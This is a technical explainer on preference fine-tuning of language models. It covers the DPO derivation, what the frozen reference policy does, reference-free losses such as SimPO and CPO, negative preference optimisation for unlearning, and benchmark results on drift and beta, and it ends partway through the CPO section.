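# Preference optimisation without a reference policy, and negative preference losses in fine-tuning

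## What preference fine-tuning optimises and what the reference policy does in it

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse, so that the model favours the better one. It normally comes after pre-training on a large body of text and a round of training on example answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of itself, called the reference policy. Some later losses drop the frozen copy. Others, from research on making models forget parts of their training data, drop the better response and only lower the probability of bad responses.

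All of these losses raise the practical question of how far training can push a model towards preferred responses, or away from unwanted ones, before its text degenerates or it loses other abilities. Much of the answer depends on what the reference policy does in the DPO loss, which is less than the loss's derivation suggests.

### Log-probabilities, example answers and preference pairs

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of its token probabilities, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so the losses work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a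 sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, which is the model under training treated as a probability distribution over responses, and $\theta$ is its weights. Every term in the sum is a token's log-probability, which is zero or negative, so a long response gets a low log-probability almost regardless of its quality. If each token has probability 0.5, a 10-token response has a log-probability of about −6.9 and a 100-token response about −69.

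Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of example answers. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses a common form of the loss, which averages the negative log-probability over the answer tokens and uses the question only as context. This loss has no term for bad answers. The fine-tuned model is usually both the starting point for preference training and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

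A preference pair contrasts two responses to the same prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model to such pairs, then sample responses from the policy and use reinforcement learning to raise their reward. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), current recipes for reasoning models still include example answers and human-feedback training, but they rely far more than before on reinforcement learning with rewards that can be checked automatically, such as for correct answers to mathematics problems.

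### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the RLHF objective and removes the separate reward model and the need to sample from the policy during training. The derivation requires a model of how people choose and a measure of distance between policies.

The Bradley–Terry model supplies the first. It assumes that every response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of someone preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

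$$p(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. A single reward function cannot represent some real preferences, such as preference cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) and those of annotators who want different things, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*.

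The distance measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two policies agree on every response and grows as the trained policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy gives little. Because the average is over responses from $\pi_\theta$, measuring this quantity requires fresh samples from that policy, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) stress in *The Importance of Online Data*.

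RLHF maximises reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

The penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from settling on a few high-scoring answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

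This problem has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt, dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into the minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$. That average equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two arguments are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, the reference policy reweighted by reward. One extra unit of reward multiplies a response's relative weight by about 2.7 when $\beta=1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$.

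As a recipe this is useless, because $Z(x)$, the partition function, is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues read the formula backwards instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone, so it is identical for both responses in a pair. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and in that difference $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a preference probability that contains nothing but policy probabilities. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the observed preferences yields the DPO loss:

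$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$ is the implicit reward. Any policy, however far from the reference, is the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective for its own implicit reward, because that reward grows with the distance. The objective therefore keeps the policy near the reference only if the fitted rewards stay moderate. In a dataset where each pair appears once, with one label, little in the loss keeps them moderate, because widening the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses always lowers the loss a little further. Raheja and Pochhi accordingly list overfitting to one-sided preferences as a known weakness of DPO.

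### The gradient and the role of beta

The gradient shows what an update does to the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The last bracket gives the direction of the update, which pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1, which is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly and close to zero when they rank it correctly by a wide margin. On the first step the policy equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight 0.5.

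The reference policy appears only in the weight, so it affects the size of each pair's update to the model and when those updates stop, but not their direction.

In the original objective, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In the loss, it sets how large the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses must be before the pair's weight becomes small. For the weight to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, the gap must grow by about 22 natural-log units from its value under the reference when $\beta=0.1$, but by only 4.4 when $\beta=0.5$. A small $\beta$ therefore lets each pair keep a substantial weight until the gap is larger, which is consistent with a weak penalty. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) scales the loss differently,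 dividing it by $\beta$, which cancels the leading $\beta$ in the gradient and leaves the weight unchanged.

### The reference as a fixed offset

Regrouping the terms of the loss makes the reference's part easier to see. Let $\Delta_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ be the policy's margin on a pair, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, write the loss for one pair as

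$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The code that Rafailov and colleagues published also computes the two differences and subtracts one from the other. Since the reference is frozen and the text of the pair never changes, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed number for each pair. A developer could compute these numbers once, store them, and delete the reference model before training starts. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) describes $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ as an adaptive margin and observes that it has little effect when the reference gives both responses similar probabilities.

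When the reference strongly favours one response, the offset has a large effect on the pair's weight. Yuan and colleagues give an example with $\beta=1$, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}=-3$ and $\Delta_\theta=-1$. The policy still makes the rejected response about 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one, but it has improved on the reference by 2 units, so the pair's weight has already dropped to 0.119. Without the offset, the weight would be 0.73. If the reference instead favours the preferred response, DPO keeps pushing the policy until it favours that response by more than the reference does.

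The offset does not measure how far the trained policy has moved from the reference. Suppose the reference gives log-probabilities of −40 to the preferred response and −42 to the rejected one. One trained policy gives −35 and −57, and another gives −60 and −82. Both trained policies have a margin of 22 and therefore the same loss, but the second has made the preferred response nearly 500 million times less likely than it was under the reference. A fall in the probability of preferred responses while the loss improves is called likelihood displacement, and the DPO loss has no term that penalises it.

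A KL penalty is estimated from text the current policy generates, and DPO never samples from the policy during training. Raheja and Pochhi note that the KL constraint in DPO holds at the optimal solution but does not restrain the policy before it gets there. Song and colleagues prove the stronger result that a DPO-trained policy can have infinite KL divergence from the reference if the preference data leave some responses uncovered. The loss has no term for a response that appears in no pair, so probability can accumulate on text to which the reference gave none. RLHF with an explicit KL penalty can control the divergence because it samples from the policy.

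The proof concerns what can happen, and early experiments were much more reassuring. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They made 22 training runs across several methods, and every 100 steps they sampled from the policy and measured its reward and its KL divergence from the reference. DPO reached a higher reward at a given divergence than reinforcement learning did, even when reinforcement learning used the true reward. But this was a small model on a narrow task, and the preference pairs were sampled from the reference itself, which is about as favourable to coverage as a test can be. They also had to measure the divergence separately, since the DPO loss does not measure it.

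### Unlearning, and where the lost probability goes

Machine unlearning is the second task in which developers push probabilities down. The aim is to remove the influence of part of a model's training data, for instance because it contains private information or copyrighted books. In Zhang and colleagues' formal setup, the forget set is the data to remove, and the retain set is everything else. The standard of comparison is a model retrained on the retain set alone. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so researchers fine-tune the existing model and check how closely it matches the retrained one.

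The simplest way to make a model unlearn the answers in a forget set is to train on them with the sign of the usual loss reversed, which lowers each answer's log-probability. A forget set contains responses to suppress but no replacements, so it resembles a preference dataset without the preferred responses. Zhang and colleagues used this resemblance to derive negative preference optimisation (NPO), which removes the preferred response from the DPO loss.

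Preference training and unlearning share a difficulty. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to one, so lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of others. Suppose a model chooses among three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training cuts the first to 0.1. The other two now share 0.9, and if nothing else about the model changed, they would keep their proportions and end at 0.54 and 0.36. In a real network, all responses depend on the same weights and the alternatives are practically unlimited, so the probability can move to text that no one wrote down or intended.

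As a baseline, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to raise the log-probability of preferred responses and lower that of rejected ones, without the weight DPO gives each pair. When summarising Reddit posts, the model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" dozens of times. They attributed this to unconstrained minimisation of likelihood. The reference policy enters DPO's gradient only through the weight, so the baseline removed both, and we can't tell from it whether a loss that keeps some weight but has no reference would also collapse.

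The redistribution is not always harmful. Song and colleagues show that when the data contain only mediocre responses, it can be right to lower the probability of both responses in a pair, provided the model generalises well enough to shift that probability to better responses outside the data. They also show that without such generalisation, DPO can raise the probability of poor responses instead.

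### How researchers score the results

Most comparisons of preference losses report results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. GPT-4 Turbo also judges each pair of answers, giving the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and a model identical to the baseline would score 50%.

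The judge favours long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. The paper's correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length term to zero. The resulting length-controlled win rate estimates what the judge would prefer if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the same change in prompt moved the score only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. That correlation was measured across 38 models of widely differing quality, so it is weaker evidence about a difference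 of two or three points between two losses applied to the same model.

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. To build it, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from fine-tuning on these 4,000 pairs. The task is then to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%), and the standard for comparison is a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

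TOFU reports two numbers. The first, model utility, measures how well the model retains the knowledge it should keep, using questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts. The model gets three scores on each set of questions: the probability of the correct answer, the word overlap between the generated and correct answers, and a score based on the truth ratio. The truth ratio is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased correct one, with each probability adjusted for length, so a model that knows the fact has a low ratio. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine scores, so a single very low score reduces it sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 give 0.30, compared with 0.72 for an ordinary average.

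Forget quality compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. It is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of whether the two models' truth ratios on the forget set questions could come from the same distribution. A high value means that the test does not detect a difference between the models, and a value below 0.05 conventionally means that it does. The test detects small differences more easily with more data, so the same p-value indicates a closer match on the 10% task, which has 400 questions, than on the 1% task, which has 40.

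## Deciding whether to keep a reference policy

Dropping the reference policy saves time and memory, and it removes an offset that can stop updates on a preference pair too early. Keeping it adds little overhead on a fixed dataset and gives some protection against drift. The amount of protection depends on the data, the learning rate and whether the model trains on stored responses or on new ones it generates.

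### What the reference costs

Each DPO step runs both responses through two models, the policy and the frozen reference. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) proposed a loss that scores a response by the policy's average log-probability per token and needs no reference. In the paper's tests, training Llama 3 8B with this loss on eight H100 GPUs took about 20% less time and about 10% less memory per GPU than with an ordinary DPO implementation. The time saving is modest because the reference only needs a forward pass, while the policy also needs a backward pass, which takes more compute.

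DPO can get most of this saving if the developer stores the reference's log-probabilities before training. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO would then match their method's memory use, but note that this is not standard practice. Storing the log-probabilities saves no time in a single run that goes through the data once, because the reference still has to process every pair. But a developer who tries six values of $\beta$, with three passes over the data each, needs to run the reference over the data only once instead of 18 times. Stored log-probabilities don't work if the developer generates new responses during training or keeps replacing the reference with newer copies of the policy.

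### The mismatch between training and generation

The more serious objection to the reference is that it can make the trained model worse. DPO compares ratios of probabilities, policy over reference, but only the policy's own probabilities matter when the model generates text. The two measures can therefore rank a pair of responses differently. Suppose the reference gives log-probabilities of −50 to the preferred response and −44 to the rejected one, and training moves them to −48 and −46. DPO's implicit rewards now rank the pair correctly, because the preferred response has become more likely and the rejected one less likely. However, the policy still gives the rejected response about 7.4 times the probability of the preferred one.

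Meng and colleagues measured how often this happens on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 instructions with responses from several language models and quality scores from GPT-4. After DPO, the preferred response had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one in almost half of the training pairs that the implicit rewards ranked correctly.

If a model misranks the two responses in a dataset pair, its output may not be worse. A deployed model samples new text one token at a time rather than choosing between the two responses, and it is extremely unlikely to reproduce either one word for word. Training it to rank them correctly helps only if the change carries over to the text it does produce.

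### Ignoring the reference when it disagrees with the label

Yuan and colleagues kept the reference and changed what it does on the pairs where it favours the rejected response, which are the pairs whose updates can fade too early in DPO. Their method, Hybrid-DPO, replaces a negative reference margin with zero:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\max\{0,\Delta_{\text{ref}}\})\big)$$

If the reference ranks the pair correctly, this is ordinary DPO. If it does not, the pair keeps a weight of at least one half until the policy ranks it correctly. In the earlier example with $\Delta_{\text{ref}}=-3$ and $\Delta_\theta=-1$, the weight rises from 0.119 to 0.73. Such pairs are common. Even a Llama 3 8B model already trained with SimPO ranked the rejected response higher in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs, so choosing a better reference does not remove the problem.

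Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B once with DPO and once with Hybrid-DPO, using the same starting checkpoint, data, learning rate and $\beta$. The DPO model assigned the preferred response a higher likelihood in 55.9% of held-out pairs, compared with 60.4% for the Hybrid-DPO model. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 24.3% with DPO and 28.8% with Hybrid-DPO. The two runs took 7.1 and 7.2 hours, so the change added almost no training time.

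Their headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version that also uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference and adds a constant margin to every pair. In the Llama 3 base setting, this version scored 34.7%, 10.4 points above DPO. The clipped margin alone gained 4.5 points over DPO, which left it below the 30.7% that SimPO, a tuned reference-free loss, scored on the same measure.

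The full version also did worse than DPO on grade-school mathematics (the GSM8K benchmark) in three of four settings. It scored 49.7% against DPO's 54.7% on the Llama 3 base model, and 70.3% against 73.5% on the instruction-tuned Llama 3. Yuan and colleagues also point out that clipping could, in principle, do harm when a label is wrong and the reference policy correctly favours the other response, because it removes the early fading that limits how much DPO learns from that label.

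### How strongly to constrain the policy

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested the reference policy more directly. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, one built on Mistral and the other (Tulu 2) on Llama 2, and varied only $\beta$. The table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the share of held-out pairs that the policy's own probabilities ranked correctly.

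| $\beta$ | Mistral: win rate | Mistral: right order | Tulu 2: win rate | Tulu 2: right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

The best values of $\beta$, 0.01 and 0.02, are five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 used by the developers of Tulu 2 and of Zephyr, a well-known Mistral model. But performance drops sharply not far below these values. Halving $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.005 lowered the Mistral model's score by nearly 4 points, and at 0.005 Tulu 2 wrote degenerate text. The smaller differences are probably noise, since Meng and colleagues report a standard deviation of about one point for the raw win rates of similar models. A 1.5-billion-parameter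 model also did best at 0.02, and it degenerated at 0.001.

The columns showing how many pairs the policy ranks correctly are relevant to the mismatch argument. As $\beta$ shrinks, the policy ranks more pairs correctly, even after the quality of its text has fallen. Tulu 2 still ranked 68% of pairs correctly when it could no longer write usable text. Ranking pairs correctly by likelihood is therefore not a sufficient goal, and a loss that optimises it directly needs some other protection against degraded text.

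Liu and colleagues traced part of the damage to a few tokens that, with a weaker constraint, became far less likely than under the reference. Some differences reached 10 natural-log units, a factor of about 22,000. Among frequent tokens, the one that ends a response had the largest drop, which fits their observation that smaller values of $\beta$ generally gave longer outputs. DPO compares the probabilities of whole responses, and that comparison does not prevent an extreme change to one token.

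### Removing the reference from the same loss

To test whether DPO needs the reference policy, Liu and colleagues replaced the implicit reward in the DPO loss with $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ when training the Mistral model, and added nothing to compensate. The best win rate was 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and the responses were on average twice as long as DPO's. Here too, the model that wrote worse text ranked more pairs correctly, 69.7% against 60.5% for DPO.

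It also needed a $\beta$ of 100, which is 10,000 times the best value for DPO. This may be because, at $\beta=100$, a pair's weight in the gradient falls below 0.01 once the preferred response leads by 0.05 log units, so the pair has almost no effect on training as soon as the policy ranks its responses correctly. Liu and colleagues offer a different but compatible explanation, that a large $\beta$ keeps the policy's output varied, which helps prevent degeneration.

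A third version kept a reference but did not give it the prompt, so the loss compared each response's probability given the prompt with its probability without the prompt. This version scored 13.63. An ordinary reference, which is given the prompt, did better than either alternative.

These results count against removing the reference alone, but the established reference-free methods make other changes too. Meng and colleagues ran a similar test on a Mistral base model. SimPO scored 21.5% with its complete loss and 11.9% without the division by length, while DPO scored 15.1%. When they kept DPO's reference but divided its log-ratios by length, its score rose to 21.0%. In that setting, nearly all of SimPO's lead over DPO came from dividing by length rather than from removing the reference. With an instruction-tuned Mistral, the same change lowered DPO from 26.8% to 21.7%, while SimPO reached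 32.1%, so this explanation does not hold for every model.

Comparisons with DPO also depend on how well DPO is tuned. ORPO, another reference-free loss, scored 14.7 in a setting comparable to Liu and colleagues' Mistral runs. That is better than DPO with the customary $\beta$ of 0.1, but worse than DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.01.

### Using a stronger model as the reference

The reference can be a model other than the starting checkpoint. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models: the official instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, which scores 20.55 on the benchmark, and Llama 3 70B, which scores 34.40.

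The Mistral policy improved from 16.25 with its own checkpoint as reference to 20.25 with the stronger Mistral, but fell to 15.37 with Llama 3. Tulu 2 improved from 10.46 to 11.17 with Llama 3, but fell to 7.85 with the stronger Mistral, which also caused degenerate text at every $\beta$ of 0.1 or less. The proposed explanation is that the reference has to resemble the policy. The two Mistral models share a base model, and Tulu 2 descends from an earlier Llama. Sharing a tokeniser, the scheme that splits text into tokens, does not seem to matter, since Tulu 2 improved with Llama 3 even though the two use different ones.

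With a suitable strong reference, the best $\beta$ rose to 1.0, 50 to 100 times the best value when the model's own checkpoint was the reference. A tight constraint makes sense when the reference is a model worth resembling. However, the Mistral policy scored slightly below its reference, so a developer who had that reference could simply have used it. In a further run, a DPO-trained Mistral served as the reference for training the original checkpoint again. The resulting policy scored 16.75 against the reference's 16.24, a gain well within the noise.

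### The reference-free loss as entropy-regularised reinforcement learning

DPO can be derived from a KL-penalised objective. Liu and colleagues showed that the plain reference-free loss can be too, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) extended the argument to SimPO. The shortest derivation replaces the reference policy with a uniform distribution.

Suppose that responses have at most $L$ tokens. The number of possible responses, $N$, is then finite, and a uniform distribution $u$ gives each of them probability $1/N$. The KL divergence from it is

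$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,u)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)+\log N\big]=\log N-H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi(y\mid x)]$ is the entropy of the policy, a quantity that grows as the policy spreads its probability over more responses. Substituting this into the RLHF objective gives

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\beta H(\pi)-\beta\log N$$

The last term is a constant, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Penalising divergence from the uniform distribution is therefore equivalent to rewarding entropy, and the objective is that of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The length limit matters because no uniform distribution exists over infinitely many responses.

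From here the steps are those of DPO. The best policy is $\pi^*(y\mid x)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, the reward is $\beta\log\pi^*(y\mid x)+\beta\log Z(x)$, and $Z(x)$ cancels in the difference between two responses. This leaves a loss that depends only on the policy's own margin $\Delta_\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\,\Delta_\theta)\big]$$

The offset form of DPO gives the same answer in one line, since a uniform reference policy assigns both responses the same probability, making $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ zero. SimPO also divides by length and adds a target margin. Çağatan and Akgün state that neither addition follows from the derivation.

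The derivation gives the reference-free loss as sound a theoretical basis as DPO's, but it is no reason to worry less about drift. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, more than 99.99% of possible responses are exactly the maximum length, and almost all of them are gibberish. An entropy bonus therefore favours long random strings, with only the reward to counteract it, whereas a KL penalty against a fine-tuned model favours text like that model's.

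### Entropy bonus against KL penalty in online training

DPO and SimPO compute neither regulariser. Çağatan and Akgün compared the two regularisers in online training, where the policy generates new responses throughout, a reward model scores them and the regulariser is an explicit part of the reward. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. With a KL penalty, the reward for each response $y$ was the reward model's score, $r_\phi(x,y)$, minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the response's probabilities under the policy and the reference. With an entropy bonus, the reward was $r_\phi(x,y)-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Dividing by the number of tokens $|y|$ stops the policy from increasing the bonus by writing longer responses. GPT-4o-mini judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

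The danger in such training is over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the text gets worse. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, training with a well-chosen KL penalty was stable at all three model sizes. With the entropy bonus, all three models over-optimised quickly, whatever its coefficient. Lowering the learning rate to $10^{-7}$ stabilised the 1B and 6.9B models. The 2.8B model over-optimised even at half that rate, with all six coefficients, and never beat its starting checkpoint. The bonus does not explain the stable runs, since the 1B model did about as well without it at the low learning rate.

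Entropy tended to fall in the stable runs and rise in the failing ones. Çağatan and Akgün's explanation is that the KL penalty grows as a policy drifts from the reference and pulls it back, while the entropy bonus grows as the policy's responses become less probable and so encourages further drift.

They then reversed the sign of the entropy term, so that it penalised variety. The 1B model trained stably at $10^{-6}$ with two of the coefficients, which suggests that the original entropy bonus had contributed to the failure. At 2.8B, no coefficient gave a stable improvement, and neither did limiting the size of each policy update far more tightly than usual.

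The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the entropy bonus is divided by length. For a summary at the 53-token limit, the largest entropy coefficient, 0.5, amounts to about 0.009 per unit of log-probability, while the KL coefficient was 0.05. The bonus could therefore have failed only because it was weak. The reversed-sign runs are partial evidence against this, since a term of the same size was enough to change the outcome at 1B. Çağatan and Akgün also ran each configuration only once, so the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable may be chance, though its failure with every coefficient is harder to explain that way.

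Reference-free losses can work on fixed data even if they fail online. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that a fixed dataset and a target margin partly replace the reference there. When they trained the 1B model with DPO, the reference margins stayed within a narrow range, so a constant could plausibly replace them. Even so, the reference made training somewhat more tolerant of a high learning rate. SimPO performed well at $2\times10^{-7}$, but at $10^{-6}$, where DPO works on this task, it over-optimised with every margin they tried, and larger margins made the over-optimisation worse.

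### When to keep the reference

If the model learns from responses it generates during training, the evidence favours keeping a reference policy with an explicit KL penalty. The Pythia runs are small and cover one task, but none of their reference-free settings worked across model sizes, and the mechanism behind the failures is general.

On a fixed dataset, the choice depends more on what else limits the training. A reference-free loss suits a developer who has broad data, a weak starting model that is not worth staying close to, and time to tune the learning rate. Meng and colleagues found that divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small without any penalty, which they attribute to low learning rates, varied data and the robustness of large models. However, they measured divergence on preferred responses from the dataset, which would miss probability that had moved to other text.

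Without a reference policy, limiting drift depends largely on the learning rate, and benchmarks of chat quality are a poor guide to setting it. When Meng and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B with SimPO at $5\times10^{-7}$, its length-controlled win rate rose from 26.0% to 44.6% and its GSM8K score fell from 78.5% to 77.0%. Doubling the learning rate raised the win rate to 53.7% but cut the GSM8K score to 57.4%. Gemma 2 9B showed almost no such loss at similar rates, so a learning rate that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

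DPO with stored reference log-probabilities is the more cautious choice when the data are narrow, the labels are noisy or the developer cannot test many abilities after training. It still requires a search over $\beta$, starting from 0.1 and moving down in small steps. If the reference ranks many pairs wrongly and the labels are reliable, clipping its margin at zero is easy to try. With a strong starting model and well-labelled data, whether to keep the reference matters less. After Meng and colleagues switched to a better reward model for labelling pairs, DPO and SimPO both had a raw win rate of 47.5% on Llama 3, and SimPO kept a lead, of 5.5 points, only after the correction for length.

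## Choosing a loss for preference pairs without a reference

In DPO, subtracting the reference's log-probabilities cancels much of the effect of response length and sets how far the policy has to move on each pair. A loss without a reference needs another way to do both. The main candidates, CPO, ORPO and SimPO, differ in how they score a response, when they stop widening the gap between the two responses in a pair, and whether they include a term that keeps the preferred response likely.

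The average log-probability per token of a response $y$ is $\ell_\theta(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The per-token probability $p_\theta(y)=e^{\ell_\theta(y)}$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities.

### Two early ranking losses

RRHF (rank responses to align language models with human feedback) and SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) both date from 2023. Meng and colleagues write them as

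$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}}=\max\big(0,\;\ell_\theta(y_l)-\ell_\theta(y_w)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC-HF}}=\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

In both losses, the first term pushes the two responses' log-probabilities apart with constant force until the preferred response leads, by any amount in RRHF and by $\delta$ in SLiC-HF, and is then zero. The second term is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response, with weight $\lambda$. RRHF averages the log-probabilities over tokens and SLiC-HF sums them, and each later loss also does one or the other.

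Sources differ on whether SLiC-HF is reference-free. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) breaks more than ten preference losses into shared components, and its table lists the fine-tuned model as SLiC-HF's reference.

### CPO: summed log-probabilities and a likelihood term

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), first used for machine translation, keeps SLiC-HF's structure but replaces the hard cut-off with DPO's logistic function:

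$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\,\Delta_\theta)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

As before, $\Delta_\theta$ is the policy's log-probability for the preferred response minus that for the rejected one. The first term is the DPO loss with the reference deleted, which did worse than DPO when Liu and colleagues trained Mistral with it alone. CPO adds the likelihood term to it, and the gradient has two parts accordingly:

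$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta_\theta)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The likelihood term restrains the policy in place of the reference. The two policies in the earlier example both had a margin of 22, with one giving the preferred response a log-probability of −35 and the other −60. The pair term is the same for both, as the DPO loss was, but with $\lambda=1$ the likelihood term makes the total loss 25 higher for the policy at −60.

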